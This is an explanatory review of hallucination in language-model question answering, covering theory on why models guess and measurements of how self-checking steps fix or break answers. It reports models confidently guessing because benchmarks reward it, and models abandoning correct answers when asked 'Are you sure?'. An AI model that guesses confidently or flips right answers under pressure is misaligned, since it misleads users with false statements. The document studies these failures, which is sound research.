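# Hallucination in language-model question answering: when checking rejects correct answers, and what confidence reports and abstention achieve

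## What hallucination is and where a checking step sits

A language model is a program that produces text after training on a large body of writing. It usually gives a fluent, specific answer to a factual question, even when its training didn't supply what it needs to answer correctly. Some of these answers are hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as fact. Builders of question-answering systems often add a checking step, which is any stage after the first answer that judges the answer, revises it, or both. This step can catch a hallucination, but it can also reject a correct answer and replace it with an invented one, so builders have to measure whether it helps.

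### Hallucination and its neighbours

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to a research paper of the same name, describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". For the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked for the title of his dissertation, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

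A reasoning slip is a different kind of error. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, although the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct count of one. Kalai and colleagues count both kinds of error as hallucinations, but someone building a check has reason to distinguish them, because working through the question again can fix a miscount but cannot supply a missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

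Hallucination is also different from unfaithfulness to a supplied document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that reads the document and answers "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts its source. That is a failure if the task is to summarise the document, but not if the task is to answer factual questions.

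In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the training data or the input, and they treat plain factual error as a separate problem. Their example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but matches the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. Abstention (declining to answer) reduces invention without adding any knowledge, while outdated knowledge needs new documents. But a reader who receives "Tokyo" is misled either way, and hardly anyone outside the developer can inspect the training data to see which kind of error occurred. *HalluLens* has to assume that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models. Truth about the world is the more usable standard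 for someone who judges answers, and by that standard a confident "Tokyo" is a hallucination.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition of hallucination shapes what a benchmark measures, so two published "hallucination rates" may count different things.

The words "presents as fact" also matter, because an answer like "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1982" warns the reader in a way that a flat "1982" does not. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four had done so in their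 own work.

Kim and colleagues then sorted the confident errors by asking the model each missed question again with different wording, instructions and amounts of randomness in word choice, but no added information. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models, answered 62% of the missed questions correctly under at least one variant and made confident errors every time on 36%. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", that 36% fell to 4%, and the models expressed uncertainty on nearly all the questions that made up the difference.

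A second attempt is less promising than the 62% suggests, because Gemma answered the typical question in that group correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%. A system that re-asks such a question has to pick out the occasional right answer from mostly wrong ones.

### Why models guess

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a large body of text, which produces a base model that assigns high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and do well on the tasks they care about. Kalai and colleagues make an argument about each stage.

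The pretraining argument starts from an idealised case in which every training statement is true, and shows that the base model will still produce falsehoods. The proof uses the base model as a classifier. Take a collection of statements, half of them true ones drawn as the training text was drawn, half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. Label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and "invalid" otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong labels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err for the probability that the model's own output is false. Then

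$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err_{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model places above the cutoff and the share of true text that falls there.

The inequality comes from adding up two kinds of mislabelling. If a fraction *f* of the falsehoods lies above the cutoff, they make up at least *f* of the model's output, because each has a probability of more than 1/|E|. If a fraction *m* of the true text lies below the cutoff, the model also places *m* of its output there, to within the gap δ. Valid statements below the cutoff can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, since none has a probability above 1/|E|, and the rest must be false. False statements therefore make up at least *f* + *m* − |V|/|E| − δ of the output, and *f* + *m* is exactly twice the labelling error, because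 each kind of statement made up half the collection.

So producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The theorem does not show that telling them apart is easy. When a fact follows no pattern and is missing from the training data, the labelling error can approach one half, which is no better than random guessing. Applying this result to a checking step is an inference, because the theorem's classifier uses probabilities, while a real check usually asks a model a question in words. Still, a model that cannot tell the true birthday from false ones when answering has no obvious source of better information when it is used to judge that answer.

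In the bound's best-known example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item drawn being new is roughly the share of items in the sample that appear only once. In this example, roughly 20% of questions drawn in the same way as the training statements will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw. A base model states dates about as often as its training text does, so it gives a date for these people too, though only one of the 365 possible dates is correct.

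The full theorem subtracts some terms from the 20%. For birthdays, one of them is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. Another, which allows for chance variation in the training sample, is about 12 points with a million training statements and about half a point with a billion. The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary (one person's birthday gives no hint of another's), that each fact can be written in only one way, that the questions follow the same distribution as the training data, and that those data contain no errors. Errors in the data should make matters worse, since a model can also repeat them. The most important assumption is that δ is small. This is a weak form of calibration, which is agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary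 pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

The bound therefore applies to base models and does not make hallucination inevitable. The paper's counterexample is a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies. This system can answer few questions, but it never hallucinates. A post-trained model, or a system with a check and the option to abstain, can also avoid the bound by leaving some questions unanswered.

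Experiments on small models support the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier form of it from Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase is about half what the bound would give with perfect calibration. Miscalibration also rose with the share, and the theory allows a lower hallucination rate when models are miscalibrated.

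They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made T5-Small less calibrated and cut its hallucination by roughly 40%, but it raised hallucination in two GPT-2 models. The link between rare facts and hallucination looks solid in these settings, but whether repetition reduces hallucination depends on the model. Neither result shows how often a current commercial system would hallucinate.

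Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive, since guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. They propose that mainstream tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions.

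OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Such scoring can therefore reward guessing, but these figures do not show that it caused the difference between the two models, which also differ in other ways.

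Accuracy is no longer the only published score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. The lowest rate is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon, so some current models guess very little by this measure. But even the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers only 68% of the questions correctly, and a builder has to decide what the system should do with the rest.

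### The stages of a question-answering system

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model produces a first answer, either "Canberra", which is right, or "Sydney", which is plausible but wrong. The system may then search the web or a collection of documents for evidence, though some systems search before the first answer and many do not search at all. Next, the checking step gives a verdict that the answer is right or wrong. The verdict may come from the same model, a different model, or a comparison with the search results. If the verdict is "wrong", a revision stage can write a new answer. Finally, the system gives an answer or abstains.

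A check that uses search again compares the answer with a document, in this case a web page. It tests whether the two agree, so a page that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital will count against the correct answer, "Canberra".

The verdict has four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Verdict | Outcome | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | right | correct acceptance | the correct answer stands |
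| Canberra | wrong | **false rejection** | a revision may put "Sydney" in its place |
| Sydney | right | **false acceptance** | the hallucination reaches the user |
| Sydney | wrong | correct rejection | a revision may supply "Canberra", or another error such as "Melbourne" |

A false rejection occurs when a check marks a correct answer as wrong, and a false acceptance occurs when it marks a wrong answer as right. In practice, reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. A check that accepts every answer makes no false rejections but catches no hallucinations, while one that rejects every answer catches all hallucinations but also discards every correct answer.

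What the user finally reads also depends on what the system does after the verdict. After a false rejection, the revision stage may write "Canberra" again, which does no harm. If the system instead abstains after every rejection, a false rejection deprives the user of a correct answer but doesn't give them a false one. After a correct rejection, the new answer comes from a model that has already been wrong once on this question, and the verdict doesn't identify the right city. A system can therefore detect an error without being able to correct it.

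Many systems ask the model to judge its answer and revise it in a single request, such as "check your answer and correct it if necessary". If the answer then changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney", an observer cannot tell whether the model judged the first answer wrong or merely wrote another one. The observer can still compare the answers before and after the check across many questions to measure how often checking changes correct answers to wrong ones.

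## Counting what a checking step fixes and what it breaks

To measure the effect of a checking step, a builder scores the system's answers to questions with known answers before and after the step, using the same rule. Each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, or right then wrong. Many published evaluations give only the overall accuracy before and after. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) explains what the four counts add to those figures.

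### The two rates and the break-even point

The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the checking step. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after it. The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading.

Let *p* be the initial accuracy. A share 1 − *p* of all questions start out wrong, and the step corrects a fraction *c* of these, which adds (1 − *p*)*c* to the accuracy. A share *p* start out right, and the step corrupts a fraction γ of these, which takes away *p*γ. The other two groups do not affect the total, so

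$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,c \;-\; p\,\gamma$$

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has counted all four groups. The step raises accuracy when the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both by 1 − *p* gives the break-even condition:

$$c \;>\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

A model with accuracy *p* gives *p*/(1 − *p*) right answers for every wrong one. That is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

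Suppose a check corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers but makes 4% of its right answers wrong. The net effect on 1,000 questions depends on how many the model answered correctly before the check.

| Initial accuracy | Right at first | Wrong at first | Fixed | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 750 | 250 | 75 | 30 | 79.5% |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 15 | 38 | 92.7% |

The check is the same in both rows, but with the better model it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. At these rates, the gains and losses balance at an initial accuracy of *c*/(*c* + γ), or about 88%. If a builder upgrades to a model above that accuracy and keeps the old check, the check will lower accuracy. At 95%, the check would have to correct more than 76% of the errors to outweigh a 4% corruption rate, and no correction rate could make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about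 5.3%.

Real rates also change with the model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. If that hypothesis is right, the correction rate falls as models get stronger, while the break-even point rises.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, applied an earlier form of the same accounting to 11 models, using a checking step that asked each model the same question again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B corrected 44.9% of its errors and corrupted 8.3% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo corrupted only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it corrected only 23.9% of its errors. It would have needed to correct about 47% to keep its accuracy from falling.

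Newer models show a similar pattern. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 170 competition mathematics problems with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 44.1% to 50.6%. With reasoning switched on, it lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 83.5%. The comparison is imperfect because switching reasoning on affected the check as well as the first answer.

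BiVerify tests an answer against the conditions of the problem and then goes through the reasoning, using mathematical software for the calculations. Across seven model settings and 1,190 answers, it fixed 261 wrong answers and broke 22 correct ones, a correction rate of 40.3% and a corruption rate of 4.1%. These rates are close to those in the worked example, but initial accuracy averaged only 45.6%, which left many wrong answers to fix, so accuracy rose by 20.1 percentage points. BiVerify produced no gain on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning, which started at 88.8%.

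Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the break-even rule and applied it to repeated self-correction on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of yes-or-no reasoning questions. Only models with a corruption rate below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to verify before revising cut its corruption rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The 0.5% boundary is specific to those models and tests. BiVerify had a corruption rate eight times as high but still greatly improved accuracy, because more than half of the answers were initially wrong.

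A check can still be useful when initial accuracy is high, if it breaks no correct answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. Checking raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 97% to 100% without breaking any correct answers.

### What the totals conceal

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 solve 200 GSM8K problems, review its answers for mistakes, and answer again. The number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183, then to 178 after a second round of review.

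Reitich calculated from the first of these drops that the review must have broken eight more answers than it fixed. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review fixed between zero and nine and broke between eight and 17. The corruption rate is therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The totals show that this review did harm, but they are little help in deciding what to do next. If the review fixed none of the nine errors, it is worthless. If it fixed all nine and broke 17 right answers, it is good at repairing errors and might be useful with some way to protect right answers. Telling these cases apart requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after the review.

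An unchanged total can hide even more changes. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a factual test that requires combining several facts, GPT-4 scored 49 both before the review and after one round. The review may have left every answer alone, or it may have broken dozens of right answers and fixed as many wrong ones. A very large drop is more informative. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The review must therefore have corrupted at least about half of the right answers, and more if it also fixed any wrong ones.

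### How answer keys made self-correction look better

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on these tests. Huang and colleagues found that two of the methods, Reflexion and RCI, had used the answer key to decide when to revise. The model tried again only if its answer didn't match the key, so the corruption rate was zero by design. The term *p*γ in the identity is then zero, and accuracy cannot fall.

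When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same help on the 200 GSM8K problems, its score rose from 191 to 195 instead of falling. Since no right answer could change, Reitich concludes that the model made exactly four corrections, out of nine possible. GPT-4 could therefore repair some of its errors once something else had identified them. But the key had supplied the verdict, and a system in real use does not have the key. (Programming is a partial exception, because a builder can often run tests on the code.)

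On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after two rounds of revision with the answer key, and fell to 41.8% after two rounds without it. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues calculated how well random guessing would do with the same key. Each question has five options, so once the key has ruled out a wrong first answer, a random pick from the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that pick is also wrong, the next is right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising. For GPT-4, guessing would reach 91.0%, well above the 85.5% the model reached by revising. After four rounds, guessing would score 100%. Most or all of the apparent gain on this test could therefore have come from the key.

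*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports that on GSM-Hard, a harder variant of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 lost none of its right answers when an answer key was used to judge its answers. Without the key, it lost 4.48% under the paper's proposed method and 13.95% under a rival method that revises repeatedly. The first thing to check in a claim that self-correction works is therefore how the answers to revise were chosen.

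### Two models, in both directions

Reitich tested whether a second model is a safer source of corrections than the model that made the error, using two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on 500 generated arithmetic problems. One model solved each problem alone, then solved it again after being shown the other model's worked solution. Reitich did not ask it to criticise that solution, so this was a revision step without a separate verdict.

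| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 0.838 | 0.346 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers broken | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Final accuracy | 0.674 | 0.852 |

In the first direction, the checking step would have lowered accuracy even if it had corrected every wrong answer, because it broke 114 answers and only 81 were wrong to begin with. Initial accuracy explains only part of the contrast between the two directions, because the rates at which answers were fixed and broken also depended on which model was helping which. If Llama's answers had changed at the rates in the right-hand column, its accuracy would have risen by about eight points, despite its high starting point.

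Mistral's gain looks less impressive given that Llama alone scored 0.838. A builder with both models could have used Llama's first answers and come within seven questions of the combined result.

### Whether measured rates carry over to new questions

The identity describes questions that have already been scored. To decide whether to switch a check on, a builder has to measure the rates on one sample and assume they will hold on the next. Reitich tested this assumption on three separately generated sets of arithmetic problems, each with the same number of problems at each of five depths (roughly, how many calculations are nested inside one another). Reitich used the rates from two sets, along with the model's initial accuracy on the third, to predict its final accuracy on the third.

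With separate rates for each depth, the predictions were off by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on average when Llama received its own worked solution, and by 2.7 to 5.1 points when the two models were different. The largest error was about 14 points. Errors of the usual size would not change the decision for a step that changes accuracy by 16 or 50 points, as in the table, but they could easily change it for a step that changes accuracy by two points.

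The mix of questions matters more. When Llama helped Mistral, one pair of rates for all depths predicted overall accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points on a new set with the same even mix of depths. When Reitich recalculated the results as if the new set contained only one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each depth reduced it to 3.8 points. The error for the even mix was small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. By analogy, rates measured on questions about famous people may not hold for questions about obscure ones, though Reitich did not test factual questions.

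In one case, Mistral helping Llama, the rates led to a clear decision to skip the step, because they predicted a loss of accuracy at every depth in the new set. Skipping it kept average accuracy at 84.9%, whereas always applying it would have lowered accuracy to 64.9%.

GSM8K problems carry no depth label, so Reitich tried sorting them by six features of the wording, such as length. The checking step also differed, with a third model, Qwen 2.5, choosing between two candidate answers from Llama. Sorting by number of sentences worked best, and the step helped on problems of up to five sentences and hurt on the 134 longer ones. But Reitich picked that feature after looking at all six and judged it on the same problems, so the result still needs to be tested on other problems.

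The rates also depend on the set-up, so a builder who changes the prompt, the model or the supporting material has to measure them again. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material from Mistral. The order in which a judging model sees the candidates changes both rates too, and the wording of the instruction can matter just as much. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors instead of simply asking again. Its correction rate rose from 29.8% to 62.3%, but its corruption rate rose from 14.0% to 45.4%. From the same first answers, those rates imply a final accuracy of about 57%, compared with 65% for simply asking again.

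The sample also needs enough wrong answers to estimate the correction rate precisely. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield only 50 wrong answers, so a measured correction rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### Evidence from outside mathematics

Most of these measurements come from math problems. Correction rates may well be lower on questions of fact, where a second attempt cannot supply missing knowledge. There is less evidence on such questions, and it is mixed.

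On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, nine of the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested gained accuracy, none by more than 1.8 points. Only GPT-4 Turbo, which had been the most accurate at the start, lost accuracy, falling from 84.3% to 82.3%. It corrected nearly half of its errors, but it also changed 11.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so it would have had to correct about 62% of its errors to break even.

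The opposite happens on very hard questions. Stav and colleagues had models critique and revise their answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 23.5%. The reported outcomes, given as shares of all questions, convert to a correction rate of 19% and a corruption rate of 52%. Accuracy rose even though the model overturned more than half of its right answers, because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones. Some of the corrections were probably luck, since a model that switches between options will sometimes land on the right one.

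In the most relevant case for factual question answering, checking fixed many more answers than it broke. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, had it judge each answer, and then had it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net gain of about 267 answers. They also report a McNemar's test statistic of 202.3, which is the squared difference between the numbers of fixed and broken answers, divided by their sum. Together, these figures imply that the model fixed roughly 310 answers and broke roughly 40, a correction rate of about 17% and a corruption rate below 1%.

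These rates differ from the error rates of the verdicts. Gemma rejected 2% of its right answers, but the corruption rate was even lower, so some of the rejected answers must have still been right after revision. It also accepted 68% of its wrong answers, which left most of its errors in place. The check helped because it corrupted so few right answers, and at the same rates it would help as long as initial accuracy was below roughly 95%.

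## When a model checks its own answer

The checking step that needs the fewest resources has the model review its own answer with nothing new to read. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. A factual question usually leaves nothing to recalculate, so the model must either recognise that its answer is wrong or answer a narrower question more accurately than it answered the original.

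The shortest procedure is a follow-up prompt such as "Are you sure? Think and answer again", which requests a new answer without a separate verdict on the first. Other systems have the model judge its first answer, then answer again with that verdict in the prompt. Chain-of-Verification instead splits the draft into claims and checks each one with a small question.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps that a single model carries out without search.

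1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that would test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It reads the draft together with these answers and writes a final version, which keeps Trump and drops the other two.

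The third step works best when the draft is not in the model's context. Language models tend to repeat text from their context, so a model given its own false claim may copy it into the answer meant to test it. The "factored" version therefore puts each checking question in a separate prompt, without the draft or the other questions. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in one pass, with the draft in its context.

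Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the versions on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. On list questions taken from Wikipedia categories, its unchecked answers averaged 0.55 right names and 4.05 wrong ones. The joint version cut the wrong names to 1.69 but also cut the right ones to 0.30. The factored version left 1.52 wrong names and 0.52 right ones, so hiding the draft preserved nearly all the correct content. Hiding the draft had no such benefit on an easier set of lists, where every version lost about a third of the right names.

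For biographies, the model also received a prompt to compare each checking answer explicitly with the draft. The share of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures suggests that, roughly, supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography and unsupported ones from about 7.3 to 3.5.

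The comparison can wrongly reject a correct draft. To illustrate an inconsistency that the check should detect, the paper uses a draft that mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas and a checking question about when Texas seceded from Mexico, with the answer 1836. Both dates are correct because they belong to different events, so flagging the draft would be a false rejection. A checking question can also produce facts about the wrong person or place, which makes a correct draft look inconsistent.

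Yes-or-no checking questions ("Does X answer the question?") worked less well than open ones, and ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated claim whether or not it was true.

These results apply only partly to a system that gives one short answer. Dropping a doubtful name from a list can still leave a useful answer, which isn't possible when the answer is a single name. If the draft is "Canberra", the obvious checking question is "What is the capital of Australia?", so the method nearly asks the same question twice. The method also did less well on very rare facts, where PerplexityAI, a search-based system, still beat it. A later variant in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) answers the checking questions from retrieved documents and flags claims it cannot verify so that the user can judge them.

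### What "are you sure?" does to yes-or-no answers

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models the 3,270 yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test set and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They ran the tests before mid-February 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones in the table.

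| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 67.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B reversed most of its answers, and the rate was almost as high for right answers as for wrong ones. Its final accuracy was slightly below that of a coin toss. GPT-4o reversed far fewer answers but still lost accuracy. At its starting accuracy, it needed to correct about 60% of its errors to avoid a loss, and it corrected fewer.

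The correction rates look high partly because the questions are yes-or-no. A model that abandons a wrong "yes" can only answer "no", which is correct. On an open question, it would still have to find the right answer. The corruption rates also need careful interpretation, because changing a correct yes-or-no answer produces an error but not an invented name or date.

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the Llama models to see what the follow-up does. They used a "tuned lens", a small trained component that converts the internal state at each of the model's layers into probabilities for the next word, to see whether "yes" or "no" was more probable at that point. In Llama 3 8B, these probabilities developed across the layers in nearly the same way after the neutral-sounding question "Are you sure?" as after the flat denial "You are wrong." The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two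 sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.0186 between the two follow-ups, compared with 0.1074 between "Are you sure?" and the model's first attempt at the question.

The answers support this for only some of the models. Llama 3 8B overturned 58.2% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 58.4% after "You are wrong", and DeepSeek V3 overturned 28.5% and 27.3%. But GPT-4o overturned 11.3% after the question and only 5.3% after the denial, while OpenAI's o1-preview overturned 13.2% and 24.3%.

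In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the conversation most influenced the final answer by removing one part at a time and recording how much the probability of that answer changed. The most influential part was most often the follow-up prompt when a model overturned a right answer, and more often the original question when it kept one. When the model kept a right answer, its own first answer was never the most influential part, so the model seems to have answered the question afresh rather than relied on what it had said.

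If the follow-up crowds out the question, repeating the question at the end should help. Doing so cut GPT-4o's corruption rate from 11.3% to 6.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 58.8% to 52.8%, but both models still lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on ten examples and Llama on four. In each example, the model kept a right answer after the follow-up. Corruption fell to zero in both models. But Llama's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which means it corrected about 2% of its errors, down from 68%. It had mostly learned to stop changing its answers. GPT-4o gained 4.1 points, so it still corrected about a quarter of its errors.

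### Verdicts on trivia questions

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer open questions, judge its answers and then answer again, which raised its accuracy on trivia from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model first gave a short answer. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, and told it to verify the answer and output only "Y" or "N". A third prompt showed it the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer to be.

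Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its verdict strongly affected whether it then changed a wrong answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers became right.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers written by GPT-4o than its own. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, while in the same experiment it accepted 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones on the same topic and 2% of the unrelated ones. This does not show that models favour their own answers, because the prompt called every answer "the candidate's answer", including Gemma's own, and the two sets of wrong answers covered different questions. Many of GPT-4o's were for questions that Gemma could answer correctly, while Gemma's own were all for questions it had got wrong.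 A model that can name the capital of Australia can easily reject "Sydney". Labels may still matter in other settings. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing the role attached to a wrong claim, for example by presenting it as a tool's output, changed how often models corrected it.

Kumaran and colleagues also found a signal inside the model that predicts the verdict. They recorded Gemma's internal state at the line break right after its answer and trained a simple classifier on it. Given two wrong answers, one that Gemma would reject and one that it would accept, the classifier could tell which was which about 96% of the time. The best prediction from outward signs, such as the model's stated confidence and the probability of the answer's words, was right about 72% of the time. The model's internal state at any point in the text depends only on the text up to that point,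 and the request for a verdict comes after the line break, so Gemma had largely evaluated its answer before it received the instruction to check it.

To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers replaced the words of the answer with averaged values, which removed almost all of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the normal internal state at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Disabling the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information. The main findings also held in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

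The signal is worse at predicting whether a correction will work. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, the classifier picked the successful correction out of a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outward signs did no better than guessing. A builder with access to a model's internals could use the signal to decide which answers to re-examine, but it is a weak guide to which revisions to trust.

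The gain in accuracy also depends on the scoring. Gemma's second answers were longer than its first and often contained hedging or reasoning, so the researchers had GPT-4o grade both. It agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones. Some of the 3.7-point gain could come from a grader crediting long answers that mention the right name. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a related problem, in which revision seems to improve accuracy because the scoring program can extract an answer it could not read before. Its remedy is to count changes in content separately from changes in format.

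### Why the two results differ

Zhang and colleagues found large losses, but Kumaran and colleagues found a gain. Their experiments differ in several ways, and neither study varied all of these separately, so any explanation of the conflicting results is partly inference.

One difference is the wording. "Are you sure?" implies doubt and calls for another answer, while Gemma was first asked for a verdict and could confirm its answer. Gemma was also shown the question again each time, the change that reduced corruption when Zhang and colleagues tried it. But no single wording was best for all the models they tested. When they asked models to review the answer for serious problems and then improve it, GPT-4o's corruption rate fell from 11.3% to 6.3%, while DeepSeek R1's rose from 7.9% to 27.8%.

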